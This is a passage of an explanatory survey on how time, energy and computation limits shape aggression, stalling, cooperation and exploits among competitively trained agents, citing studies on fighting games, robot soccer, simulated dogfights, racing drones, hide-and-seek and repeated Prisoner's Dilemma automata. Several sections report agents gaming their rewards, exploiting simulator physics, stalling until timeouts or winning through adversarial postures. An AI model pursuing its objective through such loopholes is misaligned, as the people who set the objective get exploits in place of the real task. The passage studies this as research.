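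A delayed agent doesn't know what the situation will be when its action takes effect, so Firoiu and colleagues gave some agents a second network that predicted this from the current state and the actions already queued. When three agents with a four-step delay played one another, the one that predicted all four steps ahead did far better than those that predicted two steps or none. Against a professional ranked 41st in the world, an agent with a delay of roughly 200 milliseconds lost all six games without prediction, while one that predicted ahead won three of eight.

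These results cover winning but not the balance between attack and defence. A simple calculation suggests that reaction delay should shift that balance. Suppose a punch takes 300 milliseconds to land and a block takes 50 to raise. A defender whose delay is under 250 milliseconds can wait until it sees the punch. With a longer delay, it has to guess in advance, keep its distance or attack first. Feints would also have to change, because a feint works only if the rival has time to respond before the real attack arrives. An experimenter could check this by training agents at several delays and counting their attacks, blocks and feints separately.

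### Charging agents for time

Time pressure accompanied a large change in style among agents trained by Oh, Rho and colleagues (2019) in *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In the game, Blade & Soul, two fighters each try to reduce the other's health to zero within three minutes. The researchers trained three agents against one another, with rewards intended to make one aggressive, one balanced and one defensive.

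| | Aggressive | Balanced | Defensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty per 0.1-second step | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Penalty weight for distance from the rival | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| Weight on own health against rival's | 5:5 | 5:5 | 6:4 |
| Average length of a match | 66.6 seconds | 91.7 seconds | 179.9 seconds |
| Wins and losses against professionals | 11–1 | 5–7 | 5–5 |

All three agents had the same hard limit of 180 seconds. The defensive agent, which had no time penalty, let its matches run almost exactly to that limit. The aggressive agent would have lost 14.4 points over a full match, more than the 10 points it got for winning (although the algorithm discounted later rewards and penalties). A deadline evidently does not make an agent hurry if a timeout is an acceptable result. A time penalty gives it a reason to hurry, just as doves in the Hawk-Dove game lose ground when peaceful displays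 use energy.

The difference between the aggressive and defensive agents can't be attributed to the time penalty alone, because the aggressive agent was also penalized much more for keeping its distance, and the defensive agent's reward gave more weight to its own health. Separating these effects would require agents that differed only in the time penalty. Average match length also can't show whether attacks clustered near the deadline, as the theory of animals foraging before dusk would predict.

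The professionals said the aggressive agent was hard to beat partly because human players need breaks between fights and it never gave them any. Oh and colleagues did delay all their agents' decisions by an average of 230 milliseconds to match professional reaction times. The delay was the same for every style, so it cannot explain the differences between the styles.

### Soccer robots with fragile knees

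Forceful play breaks physical machines, a limit that most video games lack. Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in simulation to play one-against-one soccer and then ran them on humanoid robots 51 centimetres tall. The agents' most dynamic steps and kicks often broke the robots' knee gears.

The researchers responded with both kinds of restriction. They set hard limits on how far each joint could be told to move, which reduced the risk of the robot hitting itself. For the knees they used a soft penalty, which deducted reward in proportion to how long and how far the torque rose above 5 newton metres. A second reward term encouraged an upright posture, because robots that leaned forward ran faster in simulation but often fell in reality.

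With these force penalties in the reward, the robots rarely broke their knee gears and still scored and defended well. They walked almost three times as fast as they did under the standard hand-written controller. The researchers report that the robots moved differently, but do not describe any shift between attack and defence. This is weak evidence that a force penalty need not make a competitor passive, provided it can win without the movements the penalty discourages.

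A separate penalty for interfering with the opponent targets aggression more directly. When a stationary opponent stood between the robot and the ball, the robot walked around it in all ten trials and scored in nine. When the opponent had the ball, the robot still defended by first walking to a position between the ball and its own goal, also in all ten trials. A designer can discourage a robot from knocking its opponent over to prevent a goal without also discouraging it from blocking.

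The real robots also had batteries, but the simulation modelled ideal motors and the agents had no reading of the charge. The robots' behaviour was so sensitive to charge that each battery was good for only 5 to 10 minutes of play. They played worse as the battery drained, but the agents had no chance to learn to save energy in training.

### Head-on attacks in simulated dogfights

In 2020 the US defence research agency DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between programs that flew simulated F-16 fighter jets. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe the agent that came second. An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone in front of its nose. The damage per second was

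$$D = \frac{3000 - d}{2500},$$

where $d$ is the distance in feet, so getting closer did more harm. Nothing in this rule counted ammunition, and an agent could keep attacking for as long as it kept its aim.

The agent switched between three separately trained policies. One was rewarded for getting behind the opponent's tail, where the opponent cannot easily shoot back. The other two, called shooters, were rewarded for pointing at the opponent from any direction, and they learned to attack from all sides, including head-on. Pope and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a reward term for the angle to the opponent's tail, so the head-on attacks came from the reward, not from a limit on the aircraft. The more aggressive shooter's reward also weighted a hit at 1,000 feet twice as heavily as one at 2,900 feet.

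In a head-on pass, each aircraft is in front of the other's gun, so the side that aims better wins. The agents received exact positions without sensor noise, could adjust their controls 50 times a second, and risked only losing a match. One agent beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0 while taking aggressive shots from the front and the side. The lack of a reaction limit may have made these attacks effective, but the trials did not test that. Retraining the agent with a delay or noise added to its view of its opponent would be a straightforward test.

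The contest did have one strict limit on movement, a floor of 1,000 feet, and an aircraft that dropped below it lost the fight. During training, Pope and colleagues added a soft penalty that began at about 1,400 feet, so the agents had a warning before they reached the floor. In 300 test fights against three other agents, the version they entered in the final lost 57 times, but never by hitting the floor. Its opponents hit the floor eight times. Here the penalty taught the agent to stay clear of the hard limit, which is a better use for a penalty than replacing a hard limit.

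### Racing drones that block and yield

Racing drones fly close to the limits of their motors. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained pairs of small drones with hard caps on motor speed and soft penalties for commanding fast turns and for crashing. A drone earned 10 points for passing a gate ahead of its rival, 5 for passing it behind, and 50 for finishing the lap first. The drones learned to overtake and block, although the reward had no term for either.

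Designers often reward racing drones for progress towards the next gate. Pasumarti and colleagues argue that this reward penalises blocking and overtaking because it encourages a drone to stay close to the straight line between gates. If they are right, drones with the same motor limits will learn different tactics under different rewards.

In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) raced up to four drones at once, at speeds of up to 22 metres a second. A collision usually ended a drone's race, but policies trained alone never learned to allow for collisions with other drones. When four copies of such a policy raced one another, they took the same line and had an 85% chance of colliding at the first gate.

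Training drones against a varied set of rivals halved collisions and added only 0.03 seconds to an average lap of 4.93 seconds. These drones learned to block opponents, but also to give way when overtaking was unsafe. All the drones had the same physical limits, so the difference came from the rivals they had trained with. A fragile agent learns to be careful only if it trains with rivals that it might hit.

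Across 64,000 simulated races, the policies trained alone finished first most often, ahead of more careful policies, even though they failed to complete most of their races. If only first place counts, their riskier strategy may be better. Geles and colleagues can shift the balance between speed and safety with a reward term for proximity to other drones, which reflects a preference rather than a physical limit.

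The human champion who raced against the drones took more risks when he was losing. He completed every solo run, but on average completed only 53% of the distance in five one-on-one races, usually because he was behind and tried increasingly aggressive manoeuvres to catch up. The learned policy completed all five races and kept the same safety margins whether it was ahead or behind. The pilot behaved like an animal that takes risks because it is short of food near dusk, though five races are too few to establish a pattern.

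### When to spend a battery in a race

Formula 1 cars have a cap on power and a limited store of electrical energy, so drivers must decide when to use that energy to attack. According to *Opponent State Inference Under Partial Observability* (2026), a driver who is within one second of the car ahead at a set point on the track gets an extra 0.5 megajoules to use on the next lap under the 2026 rules.

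That could matter, for example, if two cars each have 2 megajoules left with two straights to go, and the car behind passes if it spends at least 0.5 more than its rival on a straight. If the leader spends 1 on each straight, the chaser should wait and pass on the last one by spending 2 against 1. But the leader can keep its place by saving everything for the last straight. If the chaser passes on the first straight, it has at most 1.5 left, and the original leader can retake the place by spending 2. With the extra 0.5, the chaser can save 2.5 for the last straight, and the leader can't stop it from passing.

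In this example, the hard budget delays the attack until the end, much as the robots in the energy duel learned to wait. The extra energy then determines whether an attack can succeed. Fieni, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *Game-theoretic Energy Management Strategies With Interacting Agents in Formula 1*, calculate such choices with a much more realistic model, in which the car behind also gains from reduced air resistance. They find that a nearby rival changes how a car should distribute its energy over a lap, and their method can assess whether overtaking is possible and worthwhile. They compute the strategies by optimisation, not trial-and-error learning.

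Real drivers can't see a rival's battery charge and have to infer it from signs such as speed, which makes deception possible. A car can adjust its wings to reduce air resistance and stay fast on a straight while its electric motor is cut back. *Opponent State Inference Under Partial Observability* identifies this as the physical basis of a "counter-harvest trap". A rival that mistakes the speed for battery use would underestimate the car's remaining charge, and might attack just when the car is best able to defend.

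## When do budgets produce stalling, inactivity or exploits?

Whether a budget leads an agent to give up or wait for the clock to run out depends mostly on what the agent earns by doing nothing. Either choice can save energy or time, but unlike a racing driver who saves energy for the last straight, the agent doesn't intend to attack later.

### A price that teaches an agent to quit

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for reaching a goal, each attempt takes 20 steps, and one attempt in ten succeeds. If the designer deducts 0.1 points per step, an attempt earns 1 point on average and loses 2 to the deduction, for a net of −1. Ending the episode immediately scores 0, so a robot that can end it, say by falling over or driving out of bounds, should learn to do so. With a hard cap of 20 steps and no deduction, an attempt earns 1 point on average, and the robot should keep trying.

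Deducting points for each attempt does the most harm early in training. If an attempt loses 2 points and a success earns 10, trying raises a robot's score only if it succeeds more than 20% of the time. A robot that would reach 50% with practice could then average a net 3 points per attempt, but if it starts at 10%, it may stop trying before it improves. A hard cap doesn't have this effect because a failed attempt loses no points, but a cap too low for a beginner ever to reach the goal will also prevent learning.

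An agent can avoid an energy penalty by standing still, but it can avoid a time penalty only by ending the episode. In a contest, that can mean losing on purpose. Suppose an agent gains 10 points for a win and loses 10 for a defeat, and fighting on takes another 100 steps with a penalty of 0.1 points each. An agent with less than an even chance of winning then scores higher on average by losing immediately.

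A time penalty can also stop agents from stalling. *Diversity-based Deep Reinforcement Learning Towards Multidimensional Difficulty for Fighting Game AI* (2022) deducted 1 point per step from agents in a fighting game, and found by experiment that the agents needed this penalty to avoid stalling or repeating loops of actions. The penalty has to stay small compared with the difference in reward between winning and losing, or agents will learn to quit.

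### Running out the clock

Under a deadline, an agent that is ahead wins if the score stays the same. *Thresholded Rewards* (McMillen and Veloso, 2007) analyses timed games in which only the final result counts. In these games, the strategy most likely to win may differ from the one with the highest expected score, and it generally depends on the score and the time left.

Suppose two soccer robots have time for one more attack. A robot that attacks has a 40% chance of scoring and a 30% chance of conceding, while one that holds on to the ball prevents any further goals. Attacking gains 0.1 goals on average. But a robot one goal ahead is certain to win if it holds the ball, and has only a 70% chance of winning if it attacks. A robot one goal behind must attack to have any chance of a draw. The deadline makes the leader passive and its rival aggressive, so an experimenter who averages the two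 robots' attack rates could miss both effects.

A developer posting on a forum as DIAMBRA_AIArena described a fighting-game agent that learned a sequence of moves that tricked a scripted opponent until time ran out, although no reward specifically encouraged this. This is an anecdote, and another commenter asked whether standing still would have worked as well.

### What a draw is worth

A sumo bout has no score, so neither side has a lead to protect. Stalling there leads to a draw, and the value of a draw decides whether stalling pays. Let a win be worth $W$, a loss $L$ and a draw $D$. An agent that can force a draw should do so if its chance of winning a fight is below

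$$p^* = \frac{D-L}{W-L}.$$

In *CompetEvo* (2024), Huang, Guo and colleagues trained sumo agents whose bodies changed along with their tactics. They deducted points from both sides for a draw "to encourage confrontation", because the agents might not otherwise learn to be aggressive. *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* (2017) used the same point values in an earlier sumo game.

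| Rules | Win | Loss | Draw | Stall if the chance of winning is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw halfway between a win and a loss | 1,000 | −1,000 | 0 | 50% |
| Huang and colleagues | 2,000 | −2,000 | −1,000 | 25% |
| Bansal and colleagues | 1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 | never |

Self-play often produces evenly matched opponents. If a draw is worth 0 points, fighting and stalling earn these opponents the same reward on average, so even a tiny penalty for the energy used in fighting makes stalling better for both sides. Under the rules that Huang and colleagues used, the penalty would have to exceed 1,000 points to have this effect.

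If a small battery lets only some fights finish and the rest end in draws, starting a fight is still better than settling for a draw, provided a finished fight is worth more on average. The battery makes draws more common without making agents prefer them. This changes if attacking leaves a robot too weak to defend itself, much as driving did in the energy duel, where two champions ended up sitting still.

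A designer can also score draws differently depending on how they happen. *HARL-A* (2025), a framework for training simulated robots against one another, gives zero reward in its sumo game if both sides leave the ring together, and has a separate reward term for running out of time. This lets a designer penalize stalling without penalizing a close fight.

Agents may also settle for draws because winning is hard to learn. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) compared methods for training an agent to beat a fixed opponent. In sumo, agents trained with two earlier methods focused on getting draws, while the paper's own methods produced more wins with humanoid bodies. If agents stall under a budget, experimenters should therefore check whether a better learning algorithm removes the stalling.

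### When agents cannot see the clock

An agent that can't see the clock can't time its moves, as the game of jumping at the last moment showed. A hidden deadline can also distort its estimates of what each situation is worth. Many reinforcement learners estimate the value of a situation by adding the reward they just got to the estimated value of the next situation. When time runs out, there is no next situation. For an agent without a clock, the same place sometimes leads to something valuable and sometimes to nothing, so its estimate settles on an average.

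Pardo and colleagues use a grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20 points, to show how an agent without a clock misjudges which goals it can reach. Each move loses 1 point, staying put is free, and the episode ends after three steps. The best plan is to go to a goal if one is within three moves and otherwise stay still. An agent without a clock always heads for the nearest goal, even if it can't get there in time. By their formula, it values a square four moves from the larger goal at 12 points or more, although that goal is out of reach.

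The hidden limit led to wasted effort in that task but to inactivity in a hopping task. When later rewards counted as much as earlier ones, the agent without a clock stood still to collect its bonus for staying upright.

Pardo and colleagues trained agents on 19 simulated movement tasks, with and without the remaining time as an input. Agents that received the remaining time did significantly better overall. Those that didn't often kept up at first but then stopped improving, because more skilled agents fall over less often and so reach the time limit more often.

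An agent that can see how much time is left can also take risks at the right moment. In another of their tasks, a car in a queue has a 50% chance of moving up one place if it waits. If it overtakes, it has an 80% chance of moving up and a 10% chance of crashing. When the car is one place from the exit with two steps left, waiting first and overtaking only if that fails gets it out 90% of the time, compared with 88% for overtaking at once. With one step left, it should overtake, because that gets it out 80% of the time, compared with 50% for waiting.

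The hopping agent with a clock learned to throw itself forward at the end of the episode, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". It then fell, but this didn't reduce its reward because the episode was over. Showing an agent its remaining budget therefore prevents confusion but also makes the end of the budget easier to exploit. None of these tasks had an opponent. In a contest, a leader could use the clock to decide when to stall, and its rival could use it to decide when to gamble. The sumo wrestlers that Bansal and colleagues trained could see the time remaining, but they had no reason to stall under the scoring rules.

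### Exploits in hide-and-seek

Competition can produce exploits without any energy budget. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of hiders and seekers in a simulated arena with boxes and ramps that they could grab and lock in place. At each step, hiders gained a point if all of them were out of sight and lost a point if a seeker saw any of them. Seekers got the opposite reward and could not move for the first 40% of each 240-step game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

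The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to climb in using ramps. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the arena. After 380 million games, the seekers learned to climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the shelter. This "box surfing" worked because agents could push themselves along without touching the ground, so a seeker that gripped the box beneath it moved the box too. In reality, a rider can't move a box this way because the forces between them cancel out.

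A realistic limit may not have prevented agents from riding boxes, though this is an inference because Baker and colleagues set no energy budget. Riding a box need not use more energy than dragging one, which is a normal part of the game. A force cap low enough to stop the riding would probably stop the dragging too. The direct remedy is to let agents push themselves only when they are touching the ground.

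Packt Hub's summary of OpenAI's announcement of the work lists other exploits. Hiders abused the simulation of contact between objects to remove ramps from the arena, and seekers learned to launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. An energy budget could make exploits like these more attractive, because a simulated battery counts the energy that an agent's motors use but not any energy that the simulator creates by mistake. If ordinary movement drains the battery, an agent with a small battery has more to gain from a simulator error that pushes it without draining the battery. A designer could look for such errors by checking whether agents and objects ever gain more energy than the motors supplied.

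In rare cases, hiders picked up a box and ran away with it endlessly. A battery would stop this only if it ran out before the game ended, and one that small would also restrict ordinary play. Baker and colleagues instead deducted 10 points from agents that went too far outside an 18-metre square.

A force limit looks more promising in the food-protection game, where hiders had to keep seekers away from food. The hiders pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers couldn't move, then walled them in with boxes, instead of building a fort around the food as the researchers expected. This would have failed if the hiders had been too weak to push a seeker.

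Baker and colleagues also tried penalising hiders that went near the walls, which delayed the trapping exploit and changed its form but did not remove it. With no penalty, the exploit emerged after 35 billion training samples. It took 70 billion when the penalty applied only after the preparation phase. When the penalty applied throughout, the hiders stayed near the centre and learned to push the seekers with a long box, which took 140 billion samples.

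In a race where each agent had to get past its rival, Huang and colleagues found that spider-like agents without preliminary training could learn to jump over the opponent. A force limit would also be the natural way to stop this, because weaker legs couldn't jump as high. Huang and colleagues instead began with about 100 rounds of training that rewarded low energy use, speed and movement in the right direction, and guided agents to stay near the ground. Because they combined these rewards, we can't tell whether rewarding low energy use alone would have been enough.

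### Winning from the floor

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, found an exploit that targets the opponent instead of the simulator. They used a game by Bansal and colleagues in which a humanoid runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. They kept a trained runner fixed and trained a new blocker against it for less than 3% of the time the runner had trained. The new blocker never stood up, but lay on the ground in contorted positions. The runner fell over without the blocker touching it, and the blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker.

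To find out why the blocker was winning, Gleave and colleagues hid its position from the runner by replacing it with a fixed, typical value. The runner then won 99% of games, so the blocker's earlier wins had depended on the runner seeing it. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain those wins, because a blocker that applied no force won less than 1% of games. It is less clear whether this counts as deception. The blocker benefits from how the runner responds to its posture, but the test doesn't show that the runner expected something false.

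An energy budget would probably not have prevented these wins, though this is also an inference. Lying on the floor plausibly takes less energy than chasing and tackling a runner, so a tight budget might even encourage lying down.

The rules of the game had a clearer effect. In sumo, where a fallen agent loses, the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. In 88% of bouts, one opponent fell over trying to tackle it, but against two others the kneeling agent won only 62% and 45% of bouts, less than normal opponents did. In the blocking game, Bansal and colleagues had given a successful blocker 1,000 points if it was standing at the end and nothing if it was not, while Gleave and colleagues counted any successful block as a win. Under the original reward, lying down would have scored less, but still more than the 1,000-point loss for letting the runner through.

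Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the retrained runner. It won at least as often as the first one, this time by lying down where the runner would trip over it.

### Energy charges and natural movement

Penalizing energy use can remove some unrealistic ways of moving. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, trained a four-legged robot to travel at a set speed, with a soft penalty for the mechanical energy it used. It learned to walk at 0.375 metres a second, trot at 0.9 and bounce at 1.5, although nothing in the reward specified a gait. At the lowest speed, it used about a third as much energy per metre as a controller with a hand-designed gait. Without the energy penalty, the robot tapped its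 feet rapidly, which could burn out a real robot's motors.

Even with the energy penalty, all ten runs produced unnatural, unstable gaits when Fu and colleagues trained robots on flat ground instead of slightly rough terrain.

Their reward also shows how a designer can keep a robot from learning to end episodes early. It deducted 20 points per step for each metre per second by which the robot missed its target speed. At the lowest target, a robot standing still lost 7.5 points per step, so without a bonus it would have scored better by falling over and ending the episode. A bonus of 7.5 points per step for staying upright cancelled this loss. The robot learned to stand still early in training and began to walk only later.

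None of this training was competitive. *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* did penalize control effort in sumo to discourage jittery movement, but it also rewarded pushing and hitting the opponent. The robots that Fu and colleagues trained had a target speed, so they could not save energy by slowing down without losing reward. A fighter could learn to move efficiently and still attack, but because it has no target speed, the same penalty might teach it to move less instead.

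## Do limits on computation make agents more or less cooperative?

An agent needs time, electricity and memory to choose a move, in addition to the resources it uses to carry it out. Game theorists have studied players who are short of these, mostly using simple programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Some limits on computation make cooperation possible between selfish players, while others remove the threats that sustain it.

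### Thinking draws on the same battery

Suppose a robot has a 100 watt-hour battery, motors that draw 80 watts and a processor that draws 20. It can run for an hour. If a more elaborate planning program doubles the processor's draw, the robot can run for only 50 minutes. Planning also takes time, during which a rival can move, and the program has to fit in the robot's memory.

A limit on computation can be a hard budget or a soft penalty. A memory chip sets a hard budget, because a program that does not fit cannot run. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) illustrates a soft penalty with a guessing game. A player sees a long number and gets $2 for correctly stating whether it is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer, and gets $1 for declining to answer. If computation carried no penalty, the player should always work out the answer. Once the number is so long that the penalty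 for working it out exceeds the extra $1, the player should decline.

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), define what it means to do well under such limits. A perfectly rational agent would take the best action at every moment, which is impossible when finding that action takes time. A chess program may be certain to find the right move eventually and still take $10^{50}$ times too long. Russell and Subramanian therefore look for the best program instead of the best action. Let $L_M$ be the set of programs that machine $M$ can run, and let $V(l, M, E)$ be the score when $M$ runs program $l$ in environment $E$. A bounded-optimal agent runs

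$$l^* = \arg\max_{l \in L_M} V(l, M, E).$$

A rule of thumb can be bounded-optimal if no better program can run in the time available. In a contest, an agent's environment includes its rivals, so whether its best program cooperates depends on what their programs do.

### A machine that cannot count to ten

Suppose that in each round of a Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. A defector facing a cooperator gets 4, and the cooperator gets 0. Two players who can compute without limit, and who know they will play exactly ten rounds, defect in all of them. Nobody can retaliate after round 10, so both defect in it. Since both will defect in round 10 regardless, neither can punish a defection in round 9, so they defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Each player ends up with 10 points, when both could have had 30 by cooperating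 throughout.

*Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Neyman, 1985) showed that limiting the complexity of strategies can make cooperation possible, even between players who care only about their own payoff. The players are finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and the rival's move determines which state comes next. The strategy called "grim", which cooperates until the rival defects and then defects for good, needs only two states, one for each move.

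Against a grim rival, a player that first defects in round $k$ earns 3 points in each earlier round, 4 in round $k$, and 1 in each round after that, for a total of

$$3(k-1) + 4 + (10-k) = 2k + 11.$$

Defecting only in round 10 earns 31 points, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout and 29 for defecting from round 9 onward. Defection therefore improves the score only if it starts in the last round.

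A machine needs ten states to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in round 10. As long as the rival cooperates, the machine observes the same thing every round, so only its state can distinguish round 10 from round 9. If it returned to an earlier cooperating state, it would repeat the same loop and never defect. It therefore needs nine cooperating states and a tenth that defects. A nine-state machine can score at most 29 by defecting, so it should cooperate in every round.

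| States each machine may have | What the machines can do | Outcome over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make the same move every round | Both defect and get 10 |
| 2 to 9 | Retaliate, but not count to round 10 | Both can cooperate throughout and get 30 |
| 10 | Retaliate, or defect only in round 10 | Two grim machines are no longer stable, because either gains by switching |
| 1,023 or more | Carry out any strategy | Both defect in every round and get 10 |

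The last row follows from counting states. A machine needs $1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^9 = 1{,}023$ states to have a separate one for every possible history of its rival's moves. Cooperation is therefore impossible for both the simplest and the most capable machines.

Even a cap between two and nine states allows cooperation but does not guarantee it. Two machines that always defect are also stable, since neither can gain by changing alone.

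The cap also assumes that the machines are deterministic. Suppose a nine-state machine has eight cooperating states followed by a defecting one, and in each round it has a one-in-four chance of staying in its current cooperating state instead of moving to the next. It first defects in round 9 with probability $0.75^8$, or about 10%, and in round 10 with probability about 20%. Otherwise it cooperates to the end. Its average score against a grim rival is about 30.1, slightly more than it would get by cooperating throughout. Many reinforcement learners choose their moves partly by chance, so a small memory would not reliably stop them from exploiting the last round.

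### Cooperation between machines with large memories

Machines can cooperate even when they have many more states than there are rounds. In *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, Neyman gives the conditions for the 1985 result. For any whole number $k$, if the number of rounds $T$ is large enough and both machines have between $T^{1/k}$ and $T^k$ states, there is a stable pair of strategies with payoffs within $1/k$ of full cooperation. With $k = 3$ and 1,000 rounds, the machines could have anywhere from 10 to a billion states, if 1,000 rounds is enough for the theorem to apply.

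A machine with a billion states could easily count to 1,000, so the strategies have to fill its memory with something else. The University of Illinois lecture slides *Rationality and Complexity* outline a proof that Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis published in 1994. Each player opens with a sequence of moves that serves as its "business card", which the other has to memorise. Rubinstein (2021), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, calls this sequence "a password to heaven". The players then even out any difference in score from this exchange. After that they cooperate for long stretches, playing back a combination of the two cards at the end of each one. Any mistake triggers permanent defection. A machine that has stored the cards has too few states left to work out when it could defect without punishment.

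Papadimitriou and Yannakakis showed that even a very generous memory limit can allow cooperation, as long as the number of states grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds. Neyman's more general result in *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* requires only one of the two machines to stay below such a limit. If both have exponentially many states, the limits have no effect and the reasoning for players without limits applies.

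These numbers look less extreme when expressed in bits. A memory of $b$ bits has $2^b$ states, so an agent meets the condition if it has few bits of memory compared with the number of rounds. An ordinary computer would meet it in a long enough game.

The strategies are a bigger obstacle than the condition. Both players have to follow an intricate code without a single error, and Mor and Rosenschein, in *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, object that such patterns collapse under noise. A robot that misread one of its partner's moves would defect from then on. Two learners improving by trial and error also seem unlikely to arrive at the same password scheme, because a partial scheme earns nothing.

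### When an unused threat takes up memory

Penalizing memory use can destroy cooperation that a fixed limit on memory would allow. In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Rubinstein (1986) considers players who repeat the game forever and care first about their average payoff. If two machines earn the same payoff, the players prefer the one with fewer states.

Suppose both players start with the two-state grim machine. They cooperate, so neither machine ever enters its punishing state. One player notices that it can drop this state without losing any points and does so, leaving a machine that always cooperates. The threat of punishment that sustained cooperation is now gone, so the other player can defect every time and get 4 points a round instead of 3.

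Rubinstein proves that full cooperation cannot last under these rules if players can replace their machines at any stage. They either defect forever or alternate, with one defecting while the other cooperates. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, taking equal turns gives each player 2 points a round on average. Turn-taking survives because a machine uses the same state to take its turn at defecting and to punish its rival. If the rival defects when it should cooperate, the machine stays in that state and keeps defecting until the rival cooperates.

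Rubinstein's later chapter describes a way to restore full cooperation that comes from his 1988 work with Dilip Abreu. Both machines defect in the first round and cooperate afterwards, returning to defection if the rival defects. A machine that skipped the opening defection would face a rival that kept defecting, so the punishing state now has a use. A machine that always defects gets 2.5 points a round against this strategy, compared with 3 for cooperating. But this works only if the players choose their machines once, at the start. If they could simplify their machines during play, they would drop the punishing state after round 1.

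Engineers often remove the least-used parts of a neural network to save memory and power. If a trained agent seldom has to retaliate, removing those parts could also remove its ability to do so, which would make it easy to exploit even though its usual behaviour stayed the same.

### Charging for the count instead of the threat

Halpern and Pass also lower a player's payoff for using memory, but in their model this supports cooperation. They study "tit for tat", a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the rival's previous move. In Rubinstein's model, a machine needs two states to play it. In Halpern and Pass's model, each machine receives the rival's last move as input before it chooses, so it can retaliate without memory and needs memory only to count the rounds.

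In this game, each player receives 3 points if both cooperate and −3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the other player receives −5. A reward in round $m$ is multiplied by $\delta^m$, so defecting in the last round, $N$, gains $2\delta^N$. Tit for tat is stable if the penalty for a machine that uses memory is at least this large, the game has more than two rounds, and $\delta$ is between 0.5 and 1. At $\delta = 0.9$, the required penalty is about 0.70 points in a ten-round game but only 0.01 in a fifty-round game, because the gain from defecting in the last round is discounted more in a longer game.

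If using memory lowers only one player's payoff, that player plays tit for tat, while the other cooperates until the last round and then defects. The imbalance in memory does little damage here because the second player defects only once.

Whether penalising memory use makes agents more or less cooperative depends on which part of a strategy needs memory. In Rubinstein's model, the threat to retaliate needs it, while in Halpern and Pass's model, only defecting in the last round does. For a physical agent, the answer would depend on its sensors and design. A robot that can see the damage a rival has just done needs less memory to retaliate than one that has to recognise the rival days later.

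Mor and Rosenschein limit time instead of memory. Their players have a fixed number of clock ticks, and each comparison takes at least one tick. If either player has not moved by the end of a tick, both get nothing for that tick. A player can check whether its rival has just cooperated and still move in time. Checking whether the game is about to end takes another comparison, so the player misses a move. A rival playing the grim strategy treats the delay as a defection and defects from then on.

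In a ten-tick game with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a player that cooperates for the first eight ticks has 24 points. If it stops in tick 9 to check the count, it gets nothing for that tick and 1 point in tick 10, when both players defect. Its total is 25, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout without checking. This approach doesn't need complicated code like the password scheme does, but the rival must punish a pause as severely as an attack. In a real contest, a robot might pause because of a slow sensor, and punishing every pause would start needless fights.

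### Predicting a rival with less memory

When one side's gain is the other's loss, the players have no reason to cooperate, and the side with more computation can exploit the other. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Normally each does best by choosing at random, and neither gains on average.

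Neyman's survey describes Elchanan Ben-Porath's results for machines that play such games forever. A machine with a finite number of states eventually repeats itself, so a large enough rival can learn its pattern and win every round from then on. But the rival needs exponentially more states to do this. If one machine has $n$ states and the other has $n^2$ or even $n^{10}$, the larger machine gains little advantage when $n$ is large, because the smaller one can pick a long random sequence in advance and repeat it.

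Being unpredictable can also take effort. Halpern and Pass show that if players of rock-paper-scissors incur a penalty for choosing at random, no pair of strategies is stable. A player who randomises could avoid the penalty by switching to a fixed move that does at least as well, but a fixed move loses to a rival who anticipates it. They suggest that a tennis server's choices need only look random to a receiver for whom predicting them would take too much effort.

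The bluffing robots at the charger also had to be hard to predict, because a rival that could work out which weak robots bluff would challenge only those. If every robot had a smaller processor, the amount of bluffing could therefore stay the same. But a robot with a much larger processor than the rest might be able to work out which of them were bluffing.

### When does it pay to look ahead?

Planning ahead helps an agent more when it can see farther. In *The Introspective Agent*, Pratt, Weihs and Farhadi (2022) trained a predator and a prey together by reinforcement learning in a round arena with three obstacles. The predator gained 5 points for catching the prey and lost 1 if it failed to do so within 400 steps, while the prey lost 5 when caught. The researchers varied the predator's speed, its range of vision and how far it planned ahead. Each version of the predator faced prey that had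 trained against it.

The discount factor (the weight on later rewards) set the planning horizon and was 0.90, 0.93 or 0.99. The table gives the number of captures in 10,000 steps for predators of average speed, which were 20% faster than the prey.

| Range of vision | Low planning | Middle planning | High planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 42 | 38 | 40 |
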